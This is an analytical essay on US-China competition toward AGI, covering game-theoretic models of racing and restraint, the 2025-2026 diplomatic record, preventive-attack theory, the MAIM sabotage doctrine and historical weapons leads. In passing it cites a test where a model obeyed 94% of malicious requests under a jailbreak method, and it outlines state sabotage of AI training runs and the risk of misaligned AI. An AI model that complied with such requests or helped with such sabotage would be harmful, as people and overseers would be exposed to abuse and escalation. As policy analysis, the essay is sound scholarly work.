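C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it earns when it alone accelerates. With g at 1.2 and c at 1, C has to exceed F by 0.02 for restraint to hold if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and by 1.8 if it has a 90% chance. So when g exceeds c, restraint becomes harder as AGI seems nearer. Restraint may be hard even when AGI seems far off, since a country whose companies speed up will probably sell more in the meantime, which would make F larger than C.

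The countries can do better if each threatens to accelerate for good once the other does. Suppose a country gets 0.5 per round when both hold back, 0.3 when both accelerate and 0.7 when it accelerates alone. Restraint fails if they have to fix their pace in advance. With the threat, restraint holds unless AGI has more than about an 80% chance of arriving in the next round. But the threat is useful only if each government can tell when the other has sped up.

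RAND's Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In Root's basic game, the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. They would grow fastest if both cooperated, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by sabotaging whatever the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of striking first, and each makes the rivalry less stable. In the games of Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can help. Root thinks cooperation might become possible because of risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems with the wrong goals. In both sets of games, the countries hold back mainly because they fear a disaster that would hurt them both.

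### Why closeness can work both ways

Being close to a rival is different from expecting a short lead, and the two have opposite effects on g. When two countries are level, speeding up can easily decide which is first, so x is low. When one is years behind, speeding up changes much less, and x stays near one half. But if the runner-up will catch up soon after the winner finishes, A − B is small and coming first is worth little. The figures below are only illustrative, and they extend a model of two equal countries to unequal ones.

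| Situation | x | A − B | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals, and the winner stays ahead | 0.2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Close rivals, and the loser soon catches up | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Distant rivals, and the winner stays ahead | 0.45 | 6 | 0.3 |

A close contest is most dangerous when both governments expect the winner to stay ahead, for example because they think automated AI research will widen its lead. If they expect the loser to catch up within six months, they have much less reason to hurry, even when the contest is just as close.

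People who think near-parity should calm the rivalry usually have this second case in mind. If each expensive push gives a lead of only a few months, more effort looks futile. Parity also makes equal terms possible. Two countries that stop at the same level each give up about the same, so W − V in Grieco's formula is close to zero and even a high k barely reduces the value of the deal. A country that stopped while well ahead would be giving up a lead that its rival did not have.

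The argument has two weaknesses. A government that is level with its rival may conclude that a little more effort would be enough to win, and parity doesn't rule that out. Countries with equally capable models may also differ in chips, electricity or how widely they use AI, so each could still worry that a halt in model development would favour the other.

### Anthropic's case for a large lead

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) makes the opposite case, that a large American lead would be safer and would make talks with China more productive. In one of its two scenarios, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China will not match the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the controls have stayed loose and Chinese models are only a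 few months behind.

Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argues that a large lead would give democracies time to set rules and give the United States leverage to draw China into cooperation. Anthropic also thinks that a country can put new abilities in hacking, targeting or drone swarms to military use within weeks. That is much faster than Fearon or Ding would expect, and it would make even a small lead worth competing for.

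The safety argument has some theoretical support, since a larger lead allows more caution in Armstrong and his co-authors' model. Anthropic's evidence is weaker. It cites figures showing that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This suggests that Chinese labs have been less careful, but not that a close race made them so, since they might be just as careless if they were two years behind.

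A large national lead would also not reduce competition between American companies. OpenAI's closest rivals are in California, and it would still be competing with them if China fell two years behind. In the Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan attributed American spending on computing, estimated at a trillion dollars or more for the following year, to a race among US labs to reach AGI first.

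The claim about talks is harder to defend. Anthropic gives no example of a negotiation that went better because one side was far ahead. A weaker China might want American technology badly enough to make concessions, but it would also have good reason to refuse terms that kept it behind. The leader may also lose interest in talks, as Stafford and Trager found for large gaps. The policies Anthropic recommends for building the lead are a way of competing harder. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also competes with the labs it wants to hold back, though this does not make its argument about testing wrong.

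### What happened in 2025 and 2026

American officials were already talking about a race when they thought their country was well ahead. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership. In clips that Brookings played in June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country could not lose "the AI arms race". David Edelman, a former White House official, thought the idea of a race was used in the United States largely to justify policies that had other motives. If he is right, how much officials talk about racing is weak evidence of how close they think the contest is.

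Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model arrived in July 2026. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the American lead had "seemingly" shrunk from months to weeks for the first time. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Chow described three decisions facing Washington: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. None of these involves accepting parity. The last two are about shutting the rival out or competing harder, and the first could also be about safety.

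Within the same week, on 21 July, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing a dialogue on AI, according to Asia Times. Asia Times also reported that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They predicted that Washington would tighten its controls, and that this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Fear of being overtaken cannot fully explain the talks, because Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May, two months before Kimi K3, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

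Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements were almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither statement limited what either country could build. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, although some experts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. Beijing afterwards called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

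Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the best evidence in the record for Anthropic's worry that competition makes governments reluctant to regulate. But it does not show that he was reluctant because the race was close, since a president who thought the United States was two years ahead might say the same.

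The two countries went slightly further in November. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). At the summit, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

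Competition continued during the talks. The US rule requiring licences for large-scale Chinese use of computing power abroad took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

### Why this record cannot settle the question

These events are broadly consistent with both theories. The United States tightened its controls after a scare about parity, as it would if close contests intensify rivalry. It also agreed to talks while its lead was only a few months, which fits the view that near-parity makes talks possible. It therefore did not need a lead of 12 to 24 months to start talking, though it might need one to get more than it got in September.

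Nobody can isolate the effect of the gap, because too much else changed at the same time. The September talks also covered tariffs, rare earths, military communications and Iran, and the leaders extended a trade truce. Trump had escalated a trade war in 2025 and was unusually warm towards Xi a year later. Prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter regulation of AI. Any of these could have led to an agreement on AI, or kept it modest, regardless of the gap.

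The gap is also hard to measure. Estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed widely in July, and by mid-September newer American models had pushed it down the rankings. The summit therefore followed both a scare over the American lead and a partial recovery of that lead, so either side of the argument can cite the summit as support. Even after the recovery, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile", according to the Associated Press.

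Xi asked for coordination, while Trump resisted limits. A follower can gain from rules that slow the leader, so their positions may have depended more on which country was ahead than on the size of its lead. But China gave up nothing by making the appeal, and the behavior of two leaders over a few months is too little evidence for a general rule.

The agreements also required too little of governments to test the models. Abraham and colleagues ask when a country would give up speed, and Armstrong and his co-authors ask how much speed a team would give up for safety. An incident channel doesn't require giving up any speed, since two governments could run one while both developed AI as fast as they could.

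## Whether brief leads invite preventive attack

A state that fears a rival's lead can race to catch up or try to end the lead by attacking. Whether a short lead makes an attack more tempting depends on what the rival could do before the lead ends, what the attacker would stand to lose, and how long the attack's effects would last.

### Why a declining state may fight now

War is destructive, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why they sometimes fail to reach one even when each knows the other's strength and aims. He argues that a rising state may promise to keep treating its rival generously, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state foresees this and may fight while its chances are still good.

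As an illustration, suppose that two states dispute something worth 100, that each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and that war would destroy 15 of the 100. Each can then expect 42.5 from fighting now. If State B's chance of winning is about to rise to 70%, State B will soon expect 59.5 from a war and will settle for nothing less. That leaves at most 40.5 for State A, which therefore does better to fight at once. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers war when:

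D(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 15% of the prize, the leading state gains by attacking when the rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than about 18 percentage points.

State B could offer a large payment now, but one payment cannot make up for many years of worse terms. A slower shift is less dangerous. If State B's chance rose by two points in each of ten rounds of bargaining, State A would lose only 1.7 by waiting one more round. War would destroy 15, so State A would accept its decline.

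Powell shows that preemptive attacks can have the same cause. If striking first is a big advantage, a state that pauses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. In the example, both sides would want to strike first if their chance of winning were more than about 18 percentage points higher when they struck first than when their rival did.

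Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". AI would be an exception only if it spread through economies and armies much faster than Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that accounts like Powell's do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection seems especially apt for AI, because missiles can wreck data centres but leave intact most of the knowledge of how to train a model. The attacker might face the same problem with the same rival two years later.

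### When the shift is temporary

In Powell's model of preventive war, the rising state stays stronger for good. Most leads in AI have lasted only months, which changes a rival's incentive to attack.

In another invented example, a state would lose 20% of what is at stake over the next ten years if a rival's advance left it permanently behind, and 15% if it made an attack certain to prevent the advance. The attack would then be worthwhile. If the state would instead catch up after six months, it would bear the disadvantage for only a twentieth of the period and lose about 1%, so the attack would not be worthwhile. The disadvantage would have to last more than seven and a half years to justify it.

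But the rival might use those six months to make the loss permanent. If the chance of that is q, the expected loss from not attacking is 20q + 1(1 − q), which exceeds the loss from attacking once q is above about 74%. Few governments would be that sure. But the threshold falls quickly if the state has more to lose or can attack with smaller losses. The table gives the threshold for such cases, assuming that a temporary lag still causes a 1% loss.

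| Cost of the attack | If the permanent loss would be 20% | If it would be 50% | If it would be 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 74% | 29% | 14% |
| 5% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| 2% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The last column corresponds to a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. A government that fears losing markets and influence has little reason to accept the heavy losses of war over a six-month lead. A government that fears for its survival might consider war at odds of one in seven, and sabotage, where it would lose little, at much lower odds.

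A state considering an attack has to count the risk of escalation. Even if sabotage takes almost no resources, a 2% chance that it starts a war in which the state loses everything is an expected loss of 2%. The attack may also fail. If it works only half the time, it prevents an expected loss of 10% when a permanent loss of 20% is otherwise certain, so an attack that loses the state 15% is not worthwhile.

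A short lead is less reassuring in Powell's more general account, where a state can go to war at the height of its strength and keep what it wins, so even a brief peak creates a risk of war. The follower's safety then depends on whether the leader can secure lasting gains before its lead ends. If both countries have well-protected nuclear weapons, the leader probably can't do this by conquest, for the reasons Fearon gives, but research automation might let it do so by widening its lead.

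### Why the leader may have more reason to attack

When a lead is short, the leader is the state whose position is about to get worse, although people who discuss preventive attack usually imagine a desperate follower as the attacker.

Suppose the leader's advantage is worth 20% of what is at stake if it lasts ten years and 1% if it lasts six months. An attack that stopped the follower for the rest of the decade would gain the leader 19%, more than the 15% it would lose by attacking. With these numbers, a six-month lead can give the leader a reason to attack even though it gives the follower none.

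In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged such a war unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI would also know more about what the technology can do than a state trying to prevent a monopoly, which would have to act on a forecast.

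Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from a later version of the paper. The first is the kind of power shift that leaders expect, including its size and speed. The second and third are how well the available forms of attack would work and what the attacker would lose by using them. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because it will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first.

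When leads are short, the last two conditions may not both hold, because change can be rapid but the advantage isn't durable unless something makes it so. This lowers the danger for the follower. For the leader, an attack could make the advantage durable, but only if it set the rival back a long way. If an attack costs 15%, the leader in the example needs it to delay the rival by more than seven and a half years. One round of strikes is unlikely to do that to China, which has several strong AI companies and a large pool of researchers. Sabotage costing 2% needs to delay the rival by only a little over a year, which is easier to imagine.

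To reduce the danger, Burdette and Demelash suggest making attacks less effective. If AGI depends on very large data centres, this would mean building several in different places, with protection and spare capacity. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks their findings complicate the case for telling political leaders how powerful AI may become. Informing leaders seems better than not, but those who believe what they are told are more likely to consider an attack.

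In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the same point to argue against a US race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. Beijing may not share the first assumption, but that would be a fragile basis for peace, since it could change its mind as the project advanced.

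### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others through superintelligence would have to expect a rival to disable its project before it succeeded. The rival would have a reason to do so whether or not the state could control its AI, because a state in control could dominate the rival and a loss of control would endanger everyone.

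States could escalate their attacks in stages, starting with espionage. They would then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or insiders to tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The next stages would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building it underground. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

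*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default between AI powers but needs maintenance. It recommends that each side make clear how it would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that help rivals tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial services.

Short leads should make this kind of sabotage more effective. Setting the leader back six months erases a six-month lead but makes little difference to a five-year one. But a short lead also gives the follower less reason to sabotage the leader, because it will soon catch up anyway.

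Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates several objections he made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack isn't credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence fast enough could block the attack, so the threat might not slow anyone down. The three also describe a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoia.

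Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, which made striking first pointless. MAIM instead relies on a standing threat to strike first.

The objection about hundreds of targets is convincing for missiles but weaker for covert sabotage, since ruining one important training run might require only one well-placed intruder. But the threat of sabotage deters only if the other side knows about it, and a company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers. There are also several American companies at the frontier, so stopping one might put another in the lead.

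Short leads make the lack of a clear threshold for attack a bigger problem. Someone is always a few months ahead in AI, so a state would have to distinguish a decisive lead from many ordinary ones to avoid attacking constantly. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would help. But a state has to agree to inspections before a crisis, and it must trust that its rival will not use the findings to choose targets.

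Mazarr doubts that a single decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with benefits that take years to appear. If so, no six-month period would matter enough to justify a war. His argument is weaker for hacking, where AI capability can quickly be turned into a practical advantage, and it would fail if automated research suddenly accelerated AI progress. He also grants that leaders might be tempted to attack if they wrongly believed a decisive moment was near.

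### Less time to attack and less time to think

To attack during a rival's short lead, a state has to notice the lead, decide what to do and prepare the operation. If these steps take two months, one month and three months, a six-month lead will be over by the time the attack is ready. Companies also use their best models privately before release, so part of the lead may have passed before other states learn of it.

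Governments can prepare an attack in advance, for example by breaking into a rival's networks and waiting. During the lead they then only have to decide whether to attack, and haste does the most damage to that decision. Suppose that one alarming project in 20 really would give its owner lasting dominance, and that intelligence reviews judge such projects correctly 80% of the time. If one review finds a project dangerous, the chance that it really is dangerous is about 17%. By the earlier table, that is enough to justify an attack that would lose the attacker 15% of what it has at stake, if the rival's dominance would mean losing all of it. A government with time for only one review would therefore attack every harmless project that the review wrongly flagged, whereas a second, independent review would clear four out of five of them by lowering their estimated risk to 5%.

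RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about a contest to reach AGI. Participants wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI had given its first owner a durable advantage. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably. Estimates of a lead's size already differ widely, and how long it will last is harder to judge.

In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about rivals' AI progress is more dangerous than rapid progress. AI progress is harder to track than missiles because it is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. States that cannot see what a rival has will assume the worst, and the longer this lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She compares such a period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises. A faster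 move to AGI could therefore be safer, provided that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published tests and computing use. Once developed, AGI might also help by forecasting how each side would react in a crisis.

If Kreps is right, frequent short leads need not be dangerous as long as everyone can see them come and go. But she admits that a state betting on a temporary edge has a reason to keep it secret. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, whereas Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect it within a decade. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same volume, thinks speed is itself dangerous because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security.

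Powell's theory suggests another limit to transparency. Better information prevents wars that begin with a mistake about the other side, but it doesn't help a rising state keep its promises. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 because it had grown more confident about what Hitler wanted. If China learned for certain that an American company was weeks from a decisive strategic advantage, the knowledge would not calm its leaders. Uncertainty may restrain leaders as well as frighten them. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a repost of a RAND summary, says uncertainty may discourage "great risks" when nobody knows how large or near the danger is.

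How governments would react depends partly on what they believe. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller separates the motive for an attack from the decision to carry it out. A government may be terrified of a rival's AI and still conclude that an attack would make things worse. Mueller thinks leaders tend to avoid risks that they recognise as large, so deterrence should continue to prevent major wars. Small attacks that the attacker can deny are much harder to deter, though their effects may also be small.

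He also warns against assuming that China wants to stop American progress at all. Beijing might prefer to let American companies develop new AI capabilities first, then copy what works and put it to use faster. China would then prioritize spying over sabotage, which would damage the research it hoped to copy. This strategy is attractive when the lead is short, but would be much less so to a government that expected the leader to pull away.

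China may continue to have a fairly accurate view of American AI progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will watch American AI closely and that the companies developing it probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But it also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. This should lower the risk of an attack for now, but if these people are wrong, they might realise it late and have little time to respond.

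Rendall and colleagues weigh similar considerations without reaching a firm forecast. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless research. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might run a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Even if a rival could never carry out a disarming strike, fear of one could make states quick to attack in a crisis that began over something else, such as Taiwan. Hidden cyberattacks could add to the danger if each side entered the crisis confident of winning because it did not know that the other was inside its networks.

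If a state thinks its rival will strike while the rival has the better tools, the state has a reason to strike first, even if both expect the gap to close by the following year. This kind of crisis doesn't depend on how much a six-month lead is worth.

### Promising restraint

If a state attacks because it fears what a stronger rival will do, the rival could try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

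They find two main obstacles to making a credible promise of restraint. The first, which comes from Powell, is that the promise has to hold after AI has changed the balance of power, when breaking it may bring enormous gains and penalties that seem large today may look trivial. The second is that intentions change. A president may be sincere about restraint, but a later one may not be, and having overwhelming power might itself make a government more aggressive. Public promises are therefore weak evidence of future restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefited.

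Patell and Guest think the most convincing measures would remove the option of attacking, or at least make it very difficult. They discuss rules written into the models, hardware that prevents an AI from having certain capabilities, and changes to who may authorise its use. Several of their stronger proposals need technology that does not yet exist.

Restraint looks more practical once the rival's uncertainty is taken into account. To fear for its survival, a rival has to believe that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to destroy the rival. Suppose Beijing thinks each of these is 60% likely if the ones before it are true, which makes the chance of all three about 22%. That is above the 14% at which an attack becomes worthwhile, assuming that attacking means a 15% loss and not attacking risks a total one. If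 American measures cut the third probability from 60% to 35%, the overall chance falls below 13%, and an attack is no longer worthwhile. The measures can therefore work even if Beijing still thinks the United States might well attack.

Temporary leads also help because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival that expects to catch up needs to trust American restraint only until then. A one-year promise is easier to believe than a permanent one, since the same president may still be in office and the safeguards have less time to fail. But that year is also when the United States would gain most from breaking it.

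Physical protection is the main alternative to promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States, whether or not it wins the race, make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces. Mazarr would combine resilience with a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Resilience makes an attack less likely to succeed, and it adds little to a country's ability to harm others.

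The two approaches conflict at one point. Mueller observes that a country cannot make itself both as protected as possible and reassuringly vulnerable. In Hendrycks and colleagues' view, vulnerability stops each side from trying to dominate the other, and even a rumour that one side is fortifying its data centres could cause alarm. The other side might then attack before construction was finished. Modest measures, such as spare capacity and better computer security, seem less likely to provoke an attack than a secret underground complex.

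Patell and Guest write about promises by the stronger side, but when a lead is short, the follower needs to make a promise too. An American government that expects China to catch up within months will want to know what China will do with equal or better AI. If it gets no believable answer, it has a motive to use its lead while it lasts.

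## Three earlier weapons leads and what they did to rivalry

Great powers have held temporary weapons leads before, and historians now have records of what both sides were thinking. Three examples are HMS Dreadnought, the American atomic monopoly, and missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The battleship dates below are when each ship entered service, and the other dates are for first tests.

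| Weapon | Leader | Rival | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | just under 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | just over 4 years |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, August 1968 | Soviet Union, summer 1973 | about 5 years |

### HMS Dreadnought and the German response

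A typical battleship of 1900 had four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. HMS Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, could fire eight of them to one side, and used steam turbines to keep up a speed of almost 21 knots. Abbatiello (2016) writes in *Dreadnought, HMS* that the ship made all other battleships obsolete. Britain built it in 14 months, when a large warship normally took two years. The first comparable American ships were not ready until early 1910.

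Historians disagree about what Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted from the ship. Arthur Marder, for decades the leading historian of the subject, thought Fisher was preparing for Germany. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, follows later historians who stress the need to save money and protect trade around the world. On this view the ship was a stopgap before a faster type, the battlecruiser. Ross also suggests that Fisher hoped to shock rivals into hesitating over their own programmes. Fisher apparently thought this had worked, since his memoirs, *Memories* (reprinted in 2022), include the heading "Germany has been paralysed by the 'Dreadnought'".

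Germany hesitated only briefly. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German naval build-up, recalled in *England and the German Fleet* (1920) that the British had counted on Germany being unable to get such large ships through the canal between its North Sea and Baltic ports. The German parliament paid to enlarge the canal. Germany began building three of the new ships a year under a 1906 law and four a year under a 1908 law (Bönker, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 2015).

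The new design also hurt Britain, which had far more of the old ships than anyone else. A British official return of 1907 listed 39 completed first-class battleships. Germany had little hope of matching those, but it was only a few ships behind in dreadnoughts. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, concludes that the new type eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. The Spectator (1908) protested that it would be "fatal" to count only dreadnoughts, and the older ships did remain useful for years, but both governments knew that their value was falling.

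The naval historian John Brooks, whose argument Ross discusses, thinks Britain should have kept to its traditional policy of letting others innovate and then outbuilding them. But the American, Italian and Japanese navies were already planning ships with a full battery of heavy guns. If one of them had built such a ship first, Britain's old fleet would have lost value anyway, and Britain would have had no head start. Waiting might have gained Britain a few years at most.

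By March 1909 Britain's head start seemed to be gone. The opposition leader, Arthur Balfour, calculated that Germany could have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's ten by December 1910, according to The Spectator (1909). The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, admitted that Britain had also lost its advantage in building speed. Britain had once needed 24 months to build a ship and Germany 30, but Germany had since expanded its shipyards and its capacity to make guns and turrets, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Germany had promised not to have 13 such ships until the end of 1912, and an MP asked whether the government still believed it (Hansard, *House Of Commons*, 1909). Germany actually had five in service at the end of 1910. Balfour had predicted more than twice that number, even though battleships take years to build in open shipyards.

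Britain responded by building many more ships. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Counting ships under construction, the totals were 45 and 26. Either way, Germany had a little under 60% of the British number, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had planned for. British taxes and shipyards explain this result better than the lead of 1906. Bönker thinks clear-headed observers could see almost from the start that Germany would lose the naval race.

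Attempts to limit the race failed. Balfour complained that Britain had cut its programme ahead of the 1907 Hague peace conference while Germany kept laying down ships. This is a weaker example of unreturned restraint than it sounds, because Ross links the dropping of one battleship from the 1906 programme to Russia's defeat by Japan and better relations with France. Bönker says later talks, including a visit to Berlin by the British war minister, Richard Haldane, in February 1912, never had a chance because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage. Britain wanted to pay less for a clear superiority, and Tirpitz could block any compromise. Tirpitz blamed the British, who he said did not accept a fixed ratio between the fleets until 1913, but he was defending his own record after a lost war.

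Germany most feared attack in the years before it caught up. In February 1905 a British naval minister, Arthur Lee, said the Royal Navy could strike before the other side had read that war had begun. Tirpitz held back from asking for a larger fleet that year, partly because he thought the request might provoke a war long before the ships could help fight it. Britain did not attack. Bönker thinks the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, though it left each country hostile to the other and suspicious of its motives.

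### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan within four weeks. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still argue about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed. The United States used its new lead very quickly, against an enemy that was already close to defeat and could not retaliate in kind.

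The monopoly was much harder to use against the Soviet Union. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948, with few aircraft able to carry them. It was also sending its soldiers home while a large Soviet army stayed in central Europe. Stalin kept control of the countries that army had occupied. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman supplied the city by air and sent bombers to Britain, but the bombers were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade, though it may have discouraged him from shooting at the transport planes.

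Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended, as the theory of preventive war predicts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, argued in early 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The government never adopted the idea. NSC 68, a secret policy review of April 1950, called preventive war unacceptable to most Americans and doubted that it would succeed. It said Soviet forces could probably overrun most of Europe and Asia even after an American atomic attack. The Soviet Union had the bomb by then, but the military objection would have been at least as strong in 1947, when the United States had far fewer bombs.

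American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, using a design its spies had helped it copy. A president who had planned to exploit the rest of the lead would have had less than two months instead of the expected four years or so.

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. On 14 June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activity. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Walter Bedell Smith, the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that the Soviet plan would first ban atomic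 weapons and destroy the existing ones.

Each side proposed an order of steps that favored itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open itself to inspection and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would disarm before anyone could check on Soviet laboratories. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, American leaders were unwilling to do this because they saw the bomb as their counterweight to Soviet troops. Soviet leaders had another reason to be cautious under either order, because if the agreement later collapsed, American scientists would know how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists might not.

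At the end of December the commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A hopeful press account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* treated the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. Stalin's papers suggest that the two sides were much further apart. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve each change in the Soviet position. In October a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin agreed to add international inspection to the proposal.

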